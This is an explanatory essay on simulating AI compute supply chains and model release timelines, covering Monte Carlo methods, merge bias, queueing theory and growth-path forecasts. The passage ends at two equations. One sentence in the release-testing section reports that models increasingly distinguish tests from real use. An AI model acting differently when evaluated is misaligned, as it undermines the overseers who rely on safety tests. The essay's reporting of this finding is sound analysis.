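# Simulating AI compute supply and deployment timelines under random delays

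## The stages from chip order to released model

An AI model gets its abilities from training, in which specialised chips adjust billions of internal numbers until the model does well on a very large set of examples. Training a leading model takes roughly a hundred thousand or more of these chips working together for weeks or months, so a developer can hardly produce a new model before it has the chips to train it. The developer then needs more chips to run the finished model for users. People in the field call this computing power "compute".

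Chips, buildings and power lines often arrive late, by amounts that nobody can predict for a particular project. Forecasters therefore use a simplified simulation of the supply chain, which draws a random duration for each step and calculates when the last step finishes. Lead time is the time from deciding on or ordering something to having it ready for use. Delay is how much later than planned a step finishes. If a transformer is due 24 months after it is ordered but arrives after 30, its lead time is 30 months and its delay is six.

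### From wafer to release

The chain starts in a fab, a factory that prints circuits onto silicon wafers. Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips, designs its processors, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. Each processor needs fast memory right beside it, and a process called advanced packaging joins the two into one unit. A shortage of wafers, memory or packaging stops the unit from shipping, and all three were short in 2026. C.C. Wei, who heads TSMC (2026), told analysts in July that packaging was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth". Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August. Over the following quarter, Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, mostly because of multi-year memory orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's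 revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Wafer supply is growing, but slowly. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei listed three fabs that will add 3-nanometre capacity: one in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the second half, and one in Japan in 2028.

Server makers mount the packaged chips in racks and ship them to the site. One current Nvidia rack holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. These figures come from *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. Fans alone can't cool racks this dense, so liquid has to carry the heat away from the chips. At this density, a single large campus can also need as much electricity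 as a city.

Work on the site begins long before the racks arrive. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) divides it into planning, construction, grid connection and operation. During planning, the developer secures money, land, water and permission to build, and asks the grid operator for a connection. The operator studies the request and may have to build new lines or substations to meet it. Queues for these studies cause a good part of the wait. Under first-come, first-served rules, developers rushed to file early, some speculatively, and several operators now give priority to the projects that are most ready to build. The industry calls the time from the first connection request to the day the utility can deliver the contracted power "time to power" (Electrical Contractor, *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center*). Developers can avoid some of this wait by generating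 their own electricity. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, starts on its own gas turbines and connects to the grid later.

Builders meanwhile put up the shell and install transformers, switchgear and chillers. Crews then place the racks and wire the network (fit-out), and engineers test everything under load (commissioning). Epoch AI, which dates sites from satellite images and permits, allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, and longer if the cooling or power equipment is still missing. Nvidia, the vendor, claims that large cloud companies take about a month to bring its newest systems into production, half as long as the previous generation took, but this figure covers only the last step. The result is energised capacity, meaning data-centre capacity that has power, cooling and installed chips, and can run.

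The developer can now train a model on the new chips. After the main training run, it refines the model further and then tests it for dangerous abilities before release. Testing can lengthen the schedule. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also finds that reliable testing has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. The developer then needs compute again to release the model and serve users.

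### What waits for what

Much of this runs in parallel. TSMC can make wafers while a crew in Texas pours concrete and a utility studies the connection. The three strands meet at fit-out, and from there the steps mostly follow one another. In its barest form:

*energised date = latest of (chips arrive, building ready, power available) + fit-out and commissioning*

*release date = energised date + training + testing*

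A data centre can't start running until every part it needs is ready, so getting the chips a month early doesn't help if the transformer is still on order. Electrical equipment makes up less than a tenth of a data centre's cost, but one late element of the power chain can halt the whole project, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*.

The two lines above simplify the process. Crews can install racks before the permanent power connection is live, and some testing happens during training. A developer with older data centres may train there and use the new site for something else. Campuses also open in phases. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast March 2026 for the first phase of Fairwater, a very large Microsoft campus, and September 2027 for full operation, so the site has a series of energised dates spread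 over eighteen months. The relevant date depends on how many chips the training run needs.

### How long each stage takes

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho estimated typical lead times in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They matched each one to the level of spending at which a developer first faces it, from small projects that can rent chips to very large ones that need new fabs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) shows that some of their numbers quickly became outdated, especially the one for renting.

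| What the developer needs | Compute investment | Edelman and Ho (2025) | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 | SemiAnalysis: new capacity booked four to five months ahead |
| Bought chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year | NVIDIA: supply short until at least January 2028 |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | Electrical Contractor: 18–24 months for the shell; Song and colleagues: 18–36 months for construction |
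| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | NVIDIA: land, power and shell often two to three years; Electrical Contractor: four-year average US wait for power |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years | TSMC: two to three years to build, one to two more to ramp up |

In 2025 a customer could reserve cloud GPUs days or even hours ahead. By the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis found that on-demand GPUs of every type were sold out and that customers had already booked all capacity due online before August or September. SemiAnalysis sells rental-price data and helps AI labs find chips to rent, so its reports of scarcity warrant some caution. Still, "about zero" looks wrong for any large renter who had not reserved in advance.

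Half a year may still be a fair estimate for a buyer with a confirmed place in Nvidia's queue, but it is probably too short for anyone else. Kress expected Nvidia's revenue to grow by about 70% in its next fiscal year, while customer forecasts implied a doubling, so some orders will have to wait. Very large orders also arrive in instalments. For example, Amazon's two million GPUs, which Nvidia announced in August, will be delivered over nearly two years.

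The evidence supports the building estimate better. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that large sites in Epoch's records took from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the very largest at under two years from empty land. One outlier is xAI's first Colossus cluster, which the company reportedly built in 122 days after hearing that the job would take two years.

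Estimates of the wait for power vary widely. The four-year American average comes from the property firm JLL, and the same wait was 12 to 18 months in 2022. Song and colleagues give five to ten years for work on the grid side, and total lead times of 2 years in Mumbai, 2.5 in Dallas, 7 in Virginia and 10 in Tokyo. The biggest campuses can open in two years despite the four-year average wait for power, partly because the two periods are measured from different starting points. Epoch counts from the first land clearing, while JLL counts from the connection request, which a developer may file long before. Developers also pick places where power comes quickly, or bring their own turbines. A simulation that added a four-year wait for power to a two-year build would count the overlap twice, and one that drew the wait for Dallas and Tokyo from the same range would be wrong for both.

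Wei's figures for a new fab add up to three to five years. Edelman and Ho estimate four to five, including time for permits. They estimate that upgrading an existing fab takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months waiting for equipment. A fab that TSMC approves today will therefore contribute little before 2029 or 2030, so a simulation that stops in 2028 can treat the list of new fabs as known and only their ramp-up as uncertain. Edelman and Ho's table does not include training or testing.

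### Probability with a roast dinner

The arithmetic of uncertain dates is easier to see in a small example. A dinner can start once the roast is ready and the guest has arrived. The roast takes 60, 70 or 80 minutes, each equally likely. The guest's journey has a 70% chance of taking 50 minutes, a 20% chance of taking 70 minutes, and a 10% chance of taking 150 minutes because the trains fail.

Each of these times is a random variable, meaning that its value depends on chance. Its distribution is the set of possible values and their probabilities. The journey's median time, which it exceeds no more than half the time, is 50 minutes. Its mean, or ordinary average, is 64 minutes because rare, very slow evenings raise it. Construction times tend to be lopsided in the same way, since a two-year project can easily finish two years late but cannot finish two years early.

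We can simulate the evening by rolling a six-sided die for the roast and a ten-sided die for the journey, writing down the longer time, and repeating. This is Monte Carlo simulation, which means running a model many times with randomly drawn inputs and estimating probabilities from the results. Each pair of rolls is one run. For AI compute, a run is one simulated history from first order to last milestone. Programs that follow separate orders and sites also have to track queues within each run.

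Sorting the starting times from ten thousand runs gives a P50 of 70 minutes, meaning that dinner starts within 70 minutes in 50% of runs, and a P80 of 80 minutes. The average start is about 79 minutes. A cook who planned with averages would promise dinner at 70 minutes, because the average roast takes 70 minutes and the average journey 64. The nine-minute difference is the merge effect, the extra delay that arises when a step must wait for the latest of several inputs, and it means that a plan gives too early a date even if the average for every input is accurate.

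The critical path is the chain of steps that determines the finishing date. Shortening any other step doesn't change that date. In the dinner example, cooking the roast usually determines when dinner can start, but in one run out of six the guest arrives after the roast is ready. Similarly, chips may delay a compute project in one simulated run and a substation may delay it in another. A planner who charts only one critical path will miss this variation.

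### Which dates matter for safety

A safety-relevant milestone is a dated event that matters for AI risk. The three kinds are a capability reached, a model deployed, and a safeguard or legal duty put in place. A capability is reached when a model can first do something, such as give a novice real help with a biological weapon, whether or not anyone outside the company can use the model. Deployment lets other people use the capability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, and note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law.

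Late compute delays some of these dates more than others. A capability that needs a bigger training run can't arrive until enough computing capacity has power. Deployment also requires testing and enough chips to serve users. A legal duty usually depends on a legislature's schedule, which late hardware doesn't change. A delay can therefore change the order of events, which may matter more for safety than any single date. A simulation can estimate the chance that a safeguard arrives before the capability it is meant for, as long as it records both dates in the same run.

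Modellers disagree about what the model must include for that estimate to be trusted. Some would include every order, site and queue, because a model of total compute alone leaves out the merge effect and shared bottlenecks. Others would simulate total compute as one uncertain growth path, because outsiders cannot see the orders and a detailed model would therefore rest on guesses. Sceptics distrust both approaches because builders and developers change their plans when something runs late.

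On TSMC's July call, Wei told analysts that the company checks the progress of data centres, down to the buildings and racks, so that its chips do not end up in inventory. TSMC therefore has site-by-site detail. But Wei also discounts what customers tell him about demand, remarking that "all the truth together is not a truth", so a simulation that takes order books at face value may be unreliable. And if TSMC acts on what it learns about a late building, the chips' arrival date is no longer independent of the date the building is ready.

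## The case for simulating every order, site and queue

Operations research is the mathematical study of how factories, armies and supply chains get work done with limited people and machines. A forecaster in this field would model the supply of AI compute from individual orders and sites, because much of the delay in a supply chain comes from orders waiting in queues. An electrical transformer, for example, can't ship until the factory has worked through the orders ahead of it.

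A growth rate for total compute averages over all this waiting. It may fit the past well and still fail once builders approach the limit of a resource their sites share, because waiting times then rise much faster than the amount of work. Two separate cases help explain why. In one, a single site needs several things at once, and in the other, several sites need the same thing.

### Waiting for the latest of three inputs

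At an illustrative site, fit-out can start once the building, power and chips are all in place. None of them is ever early, and each is late by a random delay that averages three months. The three delays are independent.

The delays follow an exponential distribution, so short delays are much more common than long ones. The chance that an input is more than *t* months late is e^(−t/3), which is 37% at three months and 1.8% at twelve. The distribution is also memoryless, which means that an input already six months late will still take another three months on average.

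A planner who works with averages would expect fit-out to start three months late. Each input has a 63% chance of arriving by then, but fit-out needs all three, and the chance of that is 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or 25%. More generally, the chance that everything has arrived within *t* months of the planned date is

*F(t) = (1 − e^(−t/3))³*

Solving this for *t* gives the delay that fit-out stays within with probability *p*:

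*t = −3 ln(1 − p^(1/3))*

With *p* = 0.8, for example, the answer is 7.9 months, which is the P80.

Because the delays are memoryless, the average wait for the next input depends only on how many are still missing. The first of the three arrives after one month on average, a third of the wait for a single input. The second takes another 1.5 months on average and the last another three, so the mean total is 5.5 months. The variances of these stages (1, 2.25 and 9) add up to 12.25, so the standard deviation is 3.5 months.

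| Illustrative delay, in months | One input | Latest of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| P10 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| P50 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| P80 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| P90 | 6.9 | 10.1 |
| Chance of more than 12 months | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Chance of more than 24 months | 0.03% | 0.10% |

The merge effect is therefore 2.5 months. It also limits the gain from speeding up a single input. If the developer pays to guarantee that the chips arrive on time, this removes an average delay of three months, but fit-out starts only one month sooner because the building and the power are still late.

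The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, calls this effect "merge bias". GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of two tests that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and adding a third such test lowers it to 22%. GAO also describes a Coast Guard ship whose most worrying milestone had 57 tasks leading into it, while the programme's review listed only one risk for the whole schedule. If 57 inputs each had the illustrative delay above, the average start would be almost 14 months late. The effect is smaller when delays share a cause, because the inputs then tend to be late together.

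### From missile schedules to Monte Carlo

Project planners ran into the merge effect in the late 1950s, when the US Navy was developing the Polaris submarine missile. *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues, 1959) presented PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique), the planning method that came out of that project. Specialists estimated the shortest, longest and most likely duration of each activity. PERT turned these estimates into a mean and a variance, found the path through the project with the longest total mean duration, and used that duration as the forecast, ignoring all other paths, even those almost as long.

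D. Ray Fulkerson, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, pointed out in 1962 that this forecast is optimistic. Möhring (2012), in *D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling*, gives a short proof. A project lasts as long as its longest path. In any run, the longest path is at least as long as the path PERT uses, so the project's average duration is at least as long as PERT's forecast. The two are equal only if the same path is certain to be the longest.

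Charles Clark, one of the four people who had published PERT, looked for a better formula. *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables* (Clark, 1961) gives an exact treatment of the later of two normally distributed dates, but only approximations for three or more. Larger networks are harder still, partly because their paths share activities. Jane Hagstrom later showed that calculating the exact probability of finishing by a given date belongs to a class of problems with no known fast method, and Möhring cites this as a reason to simulate instead.

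Richard Van Slyke (1963) had already tried that at Berkeley, in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*. He drew a random duration for every activity, found the longest path, and repeated this 10,000 times. When three parallel paths each averaged 10 units of time, with a standard deviation of 1, it took 10.86 units on average for all three to finish. With ten such paths, it took 11.65. He also counted how often each activity lay on the longest path, which he called its criticality index. In one of his examples, the activity with the highest index was not on PERT's critical path.

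Van Slyke estimated that simulating a network of 200 activities would take up to 20 minutes on an IBM 7090, a large computer of the time. Today the computing time is trivial. Yet according to *Merge Event Bias in Project Evaluation Techniques*, almost all project-management courses still teach classical PERT, and software still includes it.

Simulation spread from projects to factories and supply chains, where queues matter even more. In a chip fab, a wafer returns to the same kinds of machine dozens of times and may have to wait each time. *Disruption Detection for a Cognitive Digital Supply Chain Twin* (2023) models a supplier, a manufacturer and a distributor with limited storage between them, and simulates various disruptions to see how their effects spread along the chain.

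Planners usually pick one or a few likely versions of which power plants waiting to connect to the grid will get built. *Congestion Price Uncertainty From Interconnection Queue by Monte Carlo Sampling* (2026) instead draws many versions at random to estimate how grid congestion will affect electricity prices. With the same amount of computing, random sampling did at least as well as the hand-picked scenarios, and it also showed how large the error might be. The estimates were as accurate for the full queue of 195 projects as for a queue of 20, even though each added project multiplies the number of possible outcomes.

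### How the program works

Van Slyke's method needs only a list of activities and their order. It gets awkward when two sites need the same crew, because the program then has to determine which site was ready first. Discrete-event simulation is designed for such cases. It treats a history as a series of instantaneous events, such as a transformer arriving or a crew finishing a job. Nothing changes between events, so the program can skip from one to the next. *Grid Checkpointing* (2026) describes how each event's timestamp moves the simulated clock forward.

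The program keeps an event list, which contains everything scheduled to happen, sorted by date. It follows items (here, the sites) that compete for resources (here, a commissioning crew). When a resource is busy, items wait in its queue. An update rule for each type of event determines what changes when it happens and which new events go on the list. In outline:

```
for each run:
    clock = 0, crew = free, queue = empty
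    for each site, for each of building, power, chips:
        draw a delay
        schedule "input arrives" at planned date + delay
    while the event list is not empty:
        take the earliest event and set clock to its date
        if an input arrives and the site now has all three:
            schedule "fit-out ends" at clock + fit-out time
        if fit-out ends:
            put the site at the back of the queue
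        if commissioning ends:
            record the site's energised date
            crew = free
        if crew is free and queue is not empty:
            remove the first site from the queue
            crew = busy
            draw a commissioning time
            schedule "commissioning ends" at clock + that time
    save every date from this run
```

Events with the same date need a fixed order. *ncsim* (2026), which simulates computing jobs on wireless networks, handles completions before starts, so a machine that has just become free can take a job that becomes ready at the same instant.

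In one run, again with made-up numbers, two sites both plan to start fit-out at month 0. Fit-out takes two months and commissioning takes two more, with one crew commissioning both sites. At site A, the building arrives at month 1, the chips at month 2 and the power at month 4, so fit-out ends at month 6 and the crew finishes at month 8. Site B gets its last input at month 5 and completes fit-out at month 7. The crew is still at site A, so B waits a month and opens at month 10.

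If A's power slips by another six weeks, its fit-out ends at month 7.5, after the crew has gone to B. A then waits until month 9 for the crew and opens at month 11. The extra six weeks delay A's opening by three months, while B opens a month earlier than before. Extrapolating total capacity could not reproduce this, because the result depends on which site gets the crew first.

A modeller can check the program by working through a run like this by hand and by comparing its output with the exact results for the three-input example. With the crew left out, the average delay to the start of fit-out over 10,000 runs should be within 0.07 months of 5.5 about 95% of the time. This follows from Van Slyke's calculation that 10,000 runs put the estimated mean within a fiftieth of a standard deviation of the true one. If the average is about three months instead, the program has probably drawn a single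 delay and used it for all three inputs.

The percentiles need checking as well. Van Slyke calculated that about 18,500 runs bring the whole probability curve within one percentage point of the true one, again with 95% confidence. Rare outcomes are harder to estimate. About ten runs in 10,000 should show a delay of more than 24 months, but a correct program could easily produce 4 or 17. Modellers can add runs or use variance reduction, which gives the same precision with fewer runs.

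### One crew for many sites

The shared crew in the example represents a real constraint. ThinkSet's *The Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026), a consultancy publication, reports a severe shortage of electricians, plumbers and cooling installation technicians in the United States. SemiAnalysis' *The Wild Wild West of Lego Datacenters* lists labour among the bottlenecks that financial incentives alone can't remove, and links this bottleneck to the spread of prefabricated data centres.

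Suppose that one crew serves a whole region and needs a month per site on average. Sites become ready at random moments, commissioning times follow an exponential distribution, and the crew takes sites in order of arrival. This is the simplest model in queueing theory, known as M/M/1. Its utilisation, written ρ (rho), is the share of time that the crew is busy. In the long run, the average wait before the crew starts on a site is

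*mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × mean service time*

At 80% utilisation, a site waits four months on average. With only 19% more sites, utilisation reaches 95% and the average wait rises to 19 months. A forecaster extrapolating from the industry at 80% would miss this nearly fivefold increase. Sites wait because they become ready in bunches, and crews can't save idle time from a quiet month for a busy one.

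In the illustrative example, the delay before commissioning averages 9.5 months at 80% utilisation, with 5.5 months spent waiting for the last input to arrive and four waiting for the crew. The planner who used averages and left out the queue expected a delay of three months.

Real arrivals and commissioning times won't follow the M/M/1 assumptions exactly. In 1961 the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation that allows for other patterns:

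*mean wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2 × mean service time*

Here cₐ is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the times between arrivals, and cₛ is that of the service times. Both equal 1 in the M/M/1 queue, so the formula gives the earlier result in that case. *PERT 21* (Trietsch and Baker, 2011) reports coefficients for activity times in real projects from about 0.37 to more than 2, with a median of about 1. If commissioning times varied over the same range and sites still arrived at random, the wait at 80% utilisation would range from 2.3 months to ten or more.

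Kingman's formula applies to a single crew, when the times between arrivals are independent of one another and of the commissioning times. Utilisation must be below 100%, and the approximation is most accurate near that limit. Waits are shorter than the formula suggests when several crews share one queue. Under the M/M/1 assumptions, adding a second crew and doubling the number of sites would keep utilisation at 80% but cut the average wait from 4 months to 1.8.

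Of the formula's conditions, the one most likely to fail is that the queue has had time to settle. At 95% utilisation, a queue that starts empty needs hundreds of completed jobs to get close to its long-run average, but a crew that commissions one site a month completes only 60 in five years. During a boom, sites may even become ready faster than the crew can serve them. The queue then has no long-run average to calculate, and the backlog keeps growing until demand falls or more electricians become available. A simulation can handle both cases because it can start from today's backlog and follow it month by month.

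### What researchers have simulated so far

Searches in October 2026 found no published discrete-event simulation of the AI build-out. Those searches could not cover the proceedings of the Winter Simulation Conference, which may contain one, and a company may have built one without publishing it.

A few papers address related problems. *AIReSim* (2026) is a discrete-event simulator of how failures and repairs slow down a training job on AI clusters that are already running. *REALM-Bench* (Geng, 2025) tests how well AI systems can plan the building of a GPU data centre in 15 months, when earthquakes and typhoons each have a 10% chance of striking in any quarter. Its numbers are not fitted to real projects. *AI for AI* (2026) runs 1,000 simulations of American power supply and data-centre demand from 2025 to 2031, but models both only as totals.

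*Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), by economists at the US Federal Reserve, comes closest to simulating every order, site and queue. It uses commercial records of American construction projects to forecast spending on data centres. In its sample of 1,711 projects, developers abandoned 33% before construction. The rest took an average of 11.1 months to get from plan to start, but the median was six months and one in ten took 26 months or longer. The economists then ran 1,000 simulations of the projects that were open in September 2025, choosing at random which projects were abandoned in each run.

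In the average run, investment reached an annual rate of about $370 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and 90% of runs fell between $240 billion and $450 billion. The results clustered around two values because a few projects, such as OpenAI's Stargate, are so large that total investment depends heavily on whether they survive. This is a good reason to model sites individually, since a single smooth growth curve would put the most likely outcome between the two clusters.

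Brandsaas and colleagues were forecasting spending, but their model would not work for predicting when sites will be energised. It has no chips, power connections or crews, and no project ever waits for another. It also draws the average time from plan to start once per run, with a standard deviation of half a month, which reflects only how precisely they know the average. The standard deviation between individual projects was 15 months. Leaving out this variation matters less for a national total, where early and late projects partly cancel out, but it omits most of the uncertainty in the date of one large training site.

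A full simulation would need the original planned date and the actual date of every stage at each site, including sites that developers later abandoned. If it used revised plans, it would understate the delays. It would also need the number of transformers, packaged chips and commissioned sites that each supplier or crew can deliver per month, the current backlog, and the order in which customers are served. Nvidia doesn't have to take customers in order of arrival, and a large prepayment may well move a buyer forward.

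Some of this information exists. SemiAnalysis says in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that it reviews every site in its commercial dataset dozens of times a year. TSMC has its own checks on customers' sites, and outsiders have Epoch AI's construction dates, but satellite photographs can't show a buyer's place in Nvidia's queue.

### Can anyone estimate all those numbers?

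Critics object that a model this detailed would rest on guesses. Fifty sites with five steps each would need 250 distributions, even without any queues.

Van Slyke recognized at the outset that the difficulties of collecting data were "just as grievous" for simulation as for PERT, if not worse. One of his experiments shows how much a guess about durations can matter. He took a small network from an Air Force handbook and kept each activity's shortest and longest durations fixed but changed the shape of the distribution between them. The project's average duration came out as 67.0, 71.7 or 77.6 units depending on the shape. With the original shape, the merge effect had added only about one unit to PERT's forecast of 66, so the choice of shape mattered far more than the error that simulation was supposed to fix. But the same activities most often held up the project in all three versions, so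 the simulation was a more reliable guide to where to spend money than to when the project would finish.

A modeller also doesn't have to estimate every site separately. Similar sites can share a distribution, and the modeller can use past projects to measure how far estimates tend to be off. Trietsch and Baker tested this on a family of nine projects. Eight of the nine would have missed due dates that PERT gave a 90% chance of being met, mainly because the original estimates were too optimistic. When they set each project's due date using the record of the others, eight of the nine would have finished on time. Nine projects is a small sample, and gigawatt campuses have few predecessors, but the correction used only a few numbers that any company with old schedules could calculate.

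The objection is stronger for the queues. Near full capacity, a small error in utilisation causes a large error in the estimated wait. In the example above, the wait is nine months at 90% utilisation and 19 months at 95%. An outsider can't tell how busy America's commissioning crews are to within five percentage points and may not even know how many crews there are, and more computing can't make up for not having these figures.

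But leaving the crew out of the model still amounts to guessing that the wait for one is zero, which is probably the worst guess available when builders are complaining about a shortage of electricians. A modeller who doesn't know whether crews are busy 80% or 95% of the time can run both cases and report the range. The range may be uncomfortably wide, but it shows readers that the forecast depends on the supply of crews.

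How much detail to include therefore depends on who is modelling. TSMC or a large cloud company can model individual orders because it has the records. An outsider would have to invent most of that data, and would do better to model only the few largest sites, three or four inputs for each, and one or two resources known to be scarce. Such a model still includes the merge effect and a queue, with perhaps a dozen numbers to estimate.

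Even good records can go out of date. *Congestion Price Uncertainty From Interconnection Queue by Monte Carlo Sampling* says its main limitation is that the method needs enough data and needs policies to stay stable enough for future grid connections to resemble past ones. A simulation fitted to queue data from before grid operators began to favour the readiest projects would overestimate the wait for a well-prepared site and underestimate it for a speculative one.

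## The case for simulating total compute as one uncertain growth path

Most published models of AI timelines simulate total compute directly, without sites, orders or queues. The modeller chooses a plausible range for its growth rate, draws a rate from that range in each run, and calculates when the total becomes large enough for the milestone. This requires far fewer numbers than a model of separate sites, and some of those numbers are public.

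### What a growth rate already includes

Suppose a country is building 100 data centres of equal size, and the delay at each has a standard deviation of 15 months, which is the spread the Federal Reserve economists found between projects in the time from plan to start. If the delays are independent, the average delay has a standard deviation of only 1.5 months, because the spread of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of sites. Not knowing which sites are late therefore adds little error to a forecast of the national total.

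The forecaster also doesn't need to know the average delay. If every site opens six months late, the curve of total compute moves six months to the right but stays just as steep. A growth rate calculated from chips that are already running therefore includes the usual delays.

Estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) illustrate this. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s (an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power). About 16 million were running at that point if chips take three months to go into service, and about 12 million if they take six. The extra three months reduce the running total by a quarter because the world's stock of compute was roughly tripling every year. If the delay stays constant, the running total also roughly triples every year.

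Growth slows only when delays get longer. If the average delay increases by three months every year, 12 months of planned growth takes 15 months, and fourfold annual growth falls to threefold.

Averaging reduces uncertainty less when delays are correlated. If the delays at any two of the 100 sites had a correlation of 0.2, the average delay would have a standard deviation of almost seven months, and adding more sites would barely reduce it.

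### How investment becomes capacity

A model of total compute still needs a rule for how quickly spending produces running chips. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, from his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, simulates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Davidson measures progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the quality of the algorithms. His best guess is that full automation requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. In the median simulation, this increase takes three years.

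That is more than 20-fold growth a year. If the supply of chips grew fourfold a year, it would contribute a factor of 64 over the three years. Better algorithms and a larger share of the chips going to a single training run would have to contribute the remaining factor of about 156. The simulation includes rising investment but no construction projects, so a modeller who expects slow building has to represent it as slower growth.

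Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets users run Davidson's model with random draws. Its "aggressive" version differs from the standard one only in how much compute full automation requires, so the supply side is the same in both.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, calculates investment instead of assuming it. Investors in the model spend more when they expect automation to be profitable, but adjustment costs make rapid expansion more expensive. In reality, some steps take time however much investors spend. For example, doubling the budget for a transformer doesn't halve the time it takes to build. In their essay on lead times for Epoch AI, Edelman and Ho note that GATE puts optimal investment in AI today at $25 trillion, a figure they call dubious. They also note that the model doesn't deal very explicitly with steps that have to happen one after another.

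### Adding lead times to the growth curve

Edelman and Ho tried to put those waits back without modelling any sites. They started with OpenAI's compute, which they valued at over $15 billion and which was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars in

*ln(1,000/15) / ln(2.2) = 5.3 years*

or around the end of 2030, counting from mid-2025. But their lead times get longer as projects grow, by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. They estimate that this moves the trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

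Edelman and Ho write that the delays accumulate, but they don't show how they get 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so a one-year delay for each would total 1.8 years and put the date in 2032.

They do argue that investors will scale up in steps and wait for the returns on each step before paying for the next. This suggests a way to reproduce their date. Suppose that each 2.2-fold step takes a year plus all the lead time added so far. One step adds 0.342 years of lead time, since 2.2 is about a third of the way to ten on a logarithmic scale. Over 5.33 steps, the extra waiting adds up to

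*0.342 × 5.33² / 2 = 4.9 years*

and the cluster arrives in the second half of 2035. This is a reconstruction, and Edelman and Ho may have calculated it differently.

Elsewhere, the essay says that lead times might plausibly increase by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold step, which doesn't match the one-year estimate. The table below gives the delay to the trillion-dollar cluster for all three values.

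| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Delay if added once | Delay if every step waits for the last |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.8 years (2032) | 4.9 years (2035) |
| 8 months | 1.2 years (start of 2032) | 3.2 years (start of 2034) |
| 4 months | 0.6 years (mid-2031) | 1.6 years (mid-2032) |

Whether developers wait for one step to pay off before starting the next therefore matters about as much as the lead times. Recent behaviour suggests they often don't wait. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with both Amazon and Google in April 2026 alone, long before it could know the returns on its existing capacity. The shorter delays in the middle column look more realistic as long as investors stay willing to fund expansion this early.

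### Has growth slowed down yet?

Growth has not slowed at OpenAI, where data-centre capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power grew even faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. These figures aren't directly comparable with Edelman and Ho's figure of 2.2, which is based on dollars, but OpenAI's spending has accelerated too. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

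This is only weak evidence against a slowdown. Even if every step had to wait for the previous one, the first 2.2-fold increase would be two months late, too short a delay to detect in one year of data. OpenAI's plans also imply slightly slower growth from here. It expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and reaching 12, for example, would mean growing 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projected about 10 gigawatts for the leading company by December 2027, so that part of the forecast still looks reasonable.

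The leading developers have also been growing faster than the industry that supplies them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the total, so for their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would need to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps a trillion dollars in 2027.

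A simulation that draws one growth rate for OpenAI and applies it until 2035 will, in many runs, give the company more chips than exist. Drawing the growth of world compute and the company's share separately, and capping the share below 100%, avoids this. It also shows whether the company's growth in a run comes from more factories or only from a larger share of their output.

### From compute to an automated coder

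The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Compute affects the date in two ways, which two equations describe:

*effective compute = training compute × S*

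*dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort*

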